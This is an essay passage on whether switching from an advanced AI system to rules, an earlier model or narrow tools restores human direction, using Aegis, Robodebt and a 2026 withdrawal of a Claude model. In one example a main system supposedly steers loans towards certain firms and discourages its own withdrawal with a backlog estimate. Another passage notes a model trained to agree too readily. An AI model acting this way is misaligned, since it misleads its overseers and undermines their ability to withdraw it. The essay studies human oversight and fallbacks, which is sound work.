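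Narrow tools would help here too. They would let the staff settle the 5,000 claims that the earlier model leaves, even at twice the usual time each, and still have a third of their day free. In that time the staff could check about 5,000 of the model's 45,000 decisions. If they chose these at random, they would catch only about 150 of its 1,350 mistakes, so they would do better to start with the largest payments and the refusals.

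## Does switching to older automation restore human direction?

An insurer that works through its claims on an earlier model has most of its business back, but its managers may have no more say over that business than they had the day before. Some people recommend older automation because they expect it to put humans back in charge. Five questions can test whether a switch has restored human direction:

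1. Did people decide to switch, and could they have done so against the main system's advice?
2. Whose instructions does the fallback follow?
3. Can people check its work?
4. Can people change its aims?
5. Could people withdraw the fallback too?

People with the authority to switch systems may not be the ones who really decide whether to switch. Suppose a bank's managers suspect their main system of steering loans towards certain firms, and they ask it what would happen if they withdrew it. It replies that the backlog would take a year to clear. If nobody else at the bank can estimate the backlog, the managers will find it hard to overrule that advice. They need an independent estimate and a switch that works without the main system's cooperation.

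| | Rule-based system | Earlier model | Narrow tools used by staff | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who switches | Often a monitor, at a threshold people chose | Often a monitor or the supplier | Managers, because staff have to change how they work | Managers, for the same reason |
| Whose instructions | Those of whoever wrote the rules, perhaps years ago | The organization's, within limits the supplier trained in | Those of the person using the tool | Managers' instructions and the law, as staff interpret them |
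| Checking | Anyone can compare a decision with the rules | Staff can check answers, but not reliably the reasoning | Staff see each step as they work | Reviewers can reopen a case and ask for reasons |
| Changing aims | Yes, if someone can still edit the rules safely | Prompts yes, training no | Staff choose the aims themselves | Yes, but staff may object |
| Withdrawing it too | Only if something else can do the work or the work can stop | Only if something else can do the work or the work can stop | Usually one tool at a time | Managers can stop the work or replace individuals |

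Fallbacks differ most in how far an organisation can set their aims. A benefits office can raise an income limit in a rule by editing one number. With an earlier model, it can rewrite the prompt but can't remove a tendency the model learned in training, such as agreeing too readily with whoever is asking. A tool that looks up a claimant's record is built only to find it. Staff have aims of their own and may refuse an instruction, which is inconvenient for a manager but a useful safeguard when the instruction is unlawful.

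People can check a larger share of the rules' decisions than of the earlier model's. The invented insurer's rules settle 30,000 claims a day. If comparing a decision with the rules takes a minute, its 200 staff could check every one in about a third of their working day. In the same time, they could check only about one in nine of the earlier model's decisions, because they would have to read each file.

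People working alone or with narrow tools do best on these tests but process the fewest claims. An organization that wants both volume and human direction therefore has to work out how much human direction is possible with rules or an earlier model.

### Rules as decisions made in advance

One argument for older automation is that its rules are decisions people made earlier. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for autonomous weapons, describes a military example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Killer Robots and Autonomous Weapons*. The US Navy's Aegis Combat System connects a ship's radars to its weapons, and the Navy programs it with the conditions in which its automatic defences may act. Sailors normally decide when to fire, but if missiles are arriving too fast for anyone to follow, the crew can activate a mode in which the ship defends itself.

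The Navy calls these statements *doctrine*, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). A statement might cover any object above a certain speed that is flying low towards the ship. Once the crew has activated it, nobody approves each shot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that several weapons in service for decades can select and attack targets this way under defined conditions. People still decide what counts as a threat and when to let the machine act on that definition.

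US defense policy leaves room for automated fallbacks. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves every shot. The directive covers only weapons, so a bank or ministry has to decide for itself what level is appropriate.

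A benefits office that falls back to a rule can argue that this restores some human direction. Parliament set the income limit, a programmer wrote it into the software, and the software applies it to each claim. The office directs this process more than it directs a model that weighs dozens of facts in a way nobody can trace.

The case is weaker when nobody has looked at the rules for years. An Aegis crew chooses when to activate its doctrine and watches what happens next, but an automated monitor might activate a forgotten rule base in the middle of the night. The organization could then be following decisions made by former employees for a business that has since changed.

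Supervision matters even with good rules. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* compares the US Navy's Aegis with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, whose batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Both systems follow programmed rules. Scharre attributes much of the difference between them to the people, since the Navy trained its crews to treat the automation as their own responsibility, while Patriot crews trusted it too readily. So to get direction, an organization has to install rules and also give someone the job of deciding when they apply.

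### Control without an operator at every decision

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control, *tracking* and *tracing*. Neither requires manual operation, and a person who merely presses a button when a light comes on may fail both.

Tracking means that the system reliably responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would have been different if the relevant facts or reasons had been different. One example of a failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

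Tracing requires at least one person who designed or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Someone can be responsible for a machine's action without being present when it acts, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position on autonomous weapons between those of Peter Asaro and Mark Roorda. Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders need only follow proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control in advance, but doubt that existing procedures guarantee it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would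 have to judge beforehand, including whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately. A general may not understand all this even if the procedure requires it.

Tracing and tracking favour different fallbacks. The hospital pharmacy's reordering rule easily satisfies tracing, because the pharmacist knows what it does and answers for it. It does worse on tracking, because it will keep ordering the drug even if the manufacturer recalls it as contaminated. An earlier model might read the recall notice and stop ordering, so it can respond to more of the reasons that matter. But it does less well on tracing if, as is perhaps the case, nobody at the hospital understands what else it might do.

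An organization can narrow this gap by changing the fallback's task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it had its own lane. The pharmacy could likewise use the rule to reorder only drugs without safety alerts and leave the others to the pharmacist.

Their account also describes how tracing can fail. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. The same split could easily arise between a supplier's engineers and a bank's managers when the bank uses an earlier model.

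Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it in this sense, and is guilty because of that control. Restoring human direction means the organization does what certain people want, and they may want something harmful.

### Narrow tools and the choice of aims

Advocates of *tool AI*, meaning AI that does bounded tasks on request instead of pursuing goals by itself, have a different reason for preferring limited software. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even extremely capable AI could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task. A planning service might offer a company several plans and estimate what each would cost, and the managers would pick one. Drexler thought that competition would give organizations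 little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are high and a short delay while people choose among good options seldom matters.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a related proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and recommends building powerful tools that lack at least one of them. A program that reads scanned forms lacks both generality and autonomy and leaves the clerk to decide what the form is for, so an insurance office that falls back to such tools is well within his limits.

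The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement is unstable. He reasons that a person who has to read and approve each suggestion slows the tool down, so a firm that lets its software act will outcompete one that doesn't. He also argues that agents become more capable than tools, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, what to calculate next or which experiment to try will learn more than one that waits for instructions.

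The market has since moved largely as Gwern expected. AI companies sell agents, and iXBT reported that the work coding agents do for each OpenAI researcher has grown more than tenfold.

A fallback would be under the same pressure, and a backlog would add to it. With rules and narrow tools, the hypothetical insurer leaves 5,000 claims unsettled every day. Its staff could gradually build a cruder version of the system it withdrew, without anyone deciding that they should. In the second week, a clerk who can program might write a script that passes the text from a scanned form straight to the policy lookup. Someone else might then connect the lookup to the payment tool for claims below $500. A month later, the limit could be $5,000, with staff approving payments in batches of a hundred.

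Drexler's argument holds up better for decisions such as which kinds of insurance to sell, where a week's delay does little harm. Gwern's is more convincing for routine claims, which make up most of what a fallback handles. An insurer could resist by restricting the payment tool to requests that a named person has made one at a time. But it would have to keep putting up with the delays, and a manager with a long queue would have a good reason to remove the restriction.

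### Institutions that no longer need people

Another objection applies even if the fallback is perfectly obedient. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people influence institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need their work. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them educated and content. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

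The need for officials and soldiers also limits what a government can do. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces, and the people in them can question an order or refuse it. Officials also use their own judgement when they apply laws. If AI does this work, the government no longer needs anyone's cooperation, which removes an unwritten check on its power.

On this view, replacing one program with an older one changes nothing important. Suppose a ministry has replaced ten thousand caseworkers with AI and then falls back to a set of rules. Ministers may understand the rules completely and edit them whenever they like, which restores their direction over the software. But the switch doesn't restore anyone else's influence over the ministers, because there are still no caseworkers to object when a new rule is cruel.

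Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions can drift away from human interests even when every AI system in them follows its instructions. Firms that keep people closely involved lose business to firms that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so fewer could do the work if an organization wanted them back. Limits on AI's influence are therefore likely to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and an organization that runs on a weaker fallback is sacrificing value in this way.

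This argument is about whole societies over many years, and it is largely theoretical. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself calls for better ways to measure how much influence people have lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption. A withdrawal is an interruption, but two weeks of disruption at one company can't tell us much about a whole society.

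If people have influence because institutions need them, a fallback that does less of the work restores more of that influence. At the invented insurer, falling back to rules leaves adjusters four times as many claims as falling back to the earlier model. Adjusters who threatened to resign over an unfair policy would therefore have a much stronger position under the rules. But they regain this influence partly because the fallback is less capable, and an organization has every reason to improve its fallback, which would reduce their influence.

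### What Robodebt shows about simple rules

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a test case for the idea that a rule anyone can understand will keep people in control. From 2015, the government used it to find overpaid welfare recipients. The rule took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while claiming, the government could demand money back. But benefits legally depended on what people had earned in each fortnight.

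A hypothetical worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of $26,000. He then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, so he was entitled to the full $500. Averaging his earnings over the whole year gives an income of $1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced his benefit to $50. Under the rule, he is billed $5,850 for a supposed overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights.

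The rule worked for people who earned the same amount all year. Like the program that looked for snow, it measured something that often goes with the right answer. It failed for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Some could have corrected the result with old payslips, but others were too unwell or distressed to respond to the letters, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

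A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the Commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

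Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, an average of at most about $4,300 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The two counts may cover different groups, and the government that gave the higher one had promised the inquiry while campaigning against the party responsible for the scheme.

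Robodebt passes all five tests from the government's point of view. Ministers and officials chose the rule, and the software followed their instructions. Anyone with a calculator could check a debt, and the government could have changed or withdrawn the rule at any time. But Robodebt fails almost all of the tests from the point of view of the people who received the bills. The tests therefore mean little until someone specifies who is supposed to direct the system.

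The government had also been warned. Tribunals had repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia. The summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. It later reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging. For about three years, people could check the rule, but those with the power to stop it did not.

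Robodebt wasn't a fallback, but it shows how far a simple mistake can spread when software repeats it. Scharre makes the same point about weapons, where a person's error tends to happen once but a machine can keep repeating the same error with no sign that anything is wrong. Robodebt doesn't show that rules are worse than AI models, since a model instructed to average incomes could have sent the same bills. A ministry that falls back to rules needs a body outside the chain of command, such as a tribunal, that can halt the rule itself as well as cancel one person's debt.

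### The power to refuse

A more modest position between these two is that a working fallback makes it practical to withdraw the main system. The people in charge can then refuse to keep using a system they distrust, whether or not the fallback itself restores much human direction.

The effect on a decision can be large. Suppose a fault in the insurer's main system would cost $20 million a day if it were real, but nobody is sure that it is. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, H the daily harm if it is, C the daily cost of running on the alternative, and s the chance that the alternative shares the fault. Switching is worth it on average when

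p > C / (H × (1 − s))

If the only alternative is to stop work, at a cost of $5 million a day, the managers should wait until they are more than 25 per cent sure of the fault. If they have a fallback that costs $1 million a day and certainly doesn't share the fault, they should act at 5 per cent. If there is an even chance that the fallback shares the fault, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. If that chance is 80 per cent, the threshold is 25 per cent again, and they have no more reason to act early than if they had to stop work.

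These numbers are invented, and real managers rarely know any of them. But the direction of the effect is clear, and O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a developer with an earlier model ready is more likely to withdraw a newer one in time. Without a fallback, a board that hears of a suspected fault has a strong reason to call the evidence inconclusive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the example of a pilot, which shows that this power has to be secured before it is needed. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should find out before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may find himself "locked-in", unable to avoid a collision, and he is responsible for the result because of that earlier failure. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible. A director who lets the last trained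 adjusters leave without testing any fallback is in a similar position. When the main system turns out to be faulty, she may truthfully say that she has no choice, but a year earlier she could have kept the adjusters or tested a fallback.

Being able to refuse a system is still much less than being able to direct it. A passenger who pulls the emergency cord can stop a train but can't choose where it goes. A bank's managers can withdraw a model that steers loans towards certain firms, but they won't have a lending policy of their own unless somebody at the bank can write one. If the staff have forgotten how, the managers can only choose between the policies that different machines produce.

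A fallback makes an automated system easier to stop, but it has no effect if the people in charge don't want to stop it. The Australian government could have stopped averaging incomes in 2016 without halting benefits, by falling back on examining people's earnings before sending them a bill. Instead, according to the Prime Minister's statement, ministers dismissed concerns that victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts had raised repeatedly.

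### When the customers decide nothing

Whoever controls the switch has the power to refuse, and that may not be the organization that depends on the system. When the US government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, people made every important decision. The Commerce Department sent the letter, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg, and Anthropic complied while publicly disagreeing, but Anthropic's customers found out afterwards.

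Falling back to Opus 4.8 made the withdrawal much less disruptive than a complete stop would have been. Neither the government nor Anthropic has published evidence that this affected the order. If it did, the fallback strengthened the government's power to refuse a model on behalf of people who wanted to keep it.

The customer had no part in the decision to switch, although it could choose another Claude model as its default. Opus 4.8 followed the customer's instructions as Fable 5 had, within limits that Anthropic had set for both. The customer could check Opus 4.8's answers about as well as Fable 5's, and it could change the prompts but not the training. By these tests, the switch left the customer's direction over its own work almost unchanged. It also showed that the customer had never controlled whether the main system stayed in service.

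Public direction of AI is a separate matter, and the order may count as a success there, because officials who believed a model was dangerous had it out of service within hours. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It said this order did not meet those standards. If Anthropic was right, human officials had control over the model, but the public had little means of checking how they used that control.

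Customers outside the United States had even less influence over the decision. British voters, for example, have no vote on the US Commerce Department, though they can remove a British minister over such an order. The UK's minister for AI and online safety, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that he also pointed to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips.

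The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look at how deeply they had built AI models into their tools and what they needed to do to keep operating. Companies could not have kept Fable 5, but one that already had trained staff, a rule-based program or a tested model from another supplier could have turned down Opus 4.8 that evening and used one of those instead. A company that had only Claude would have had to stop work to turn it down.
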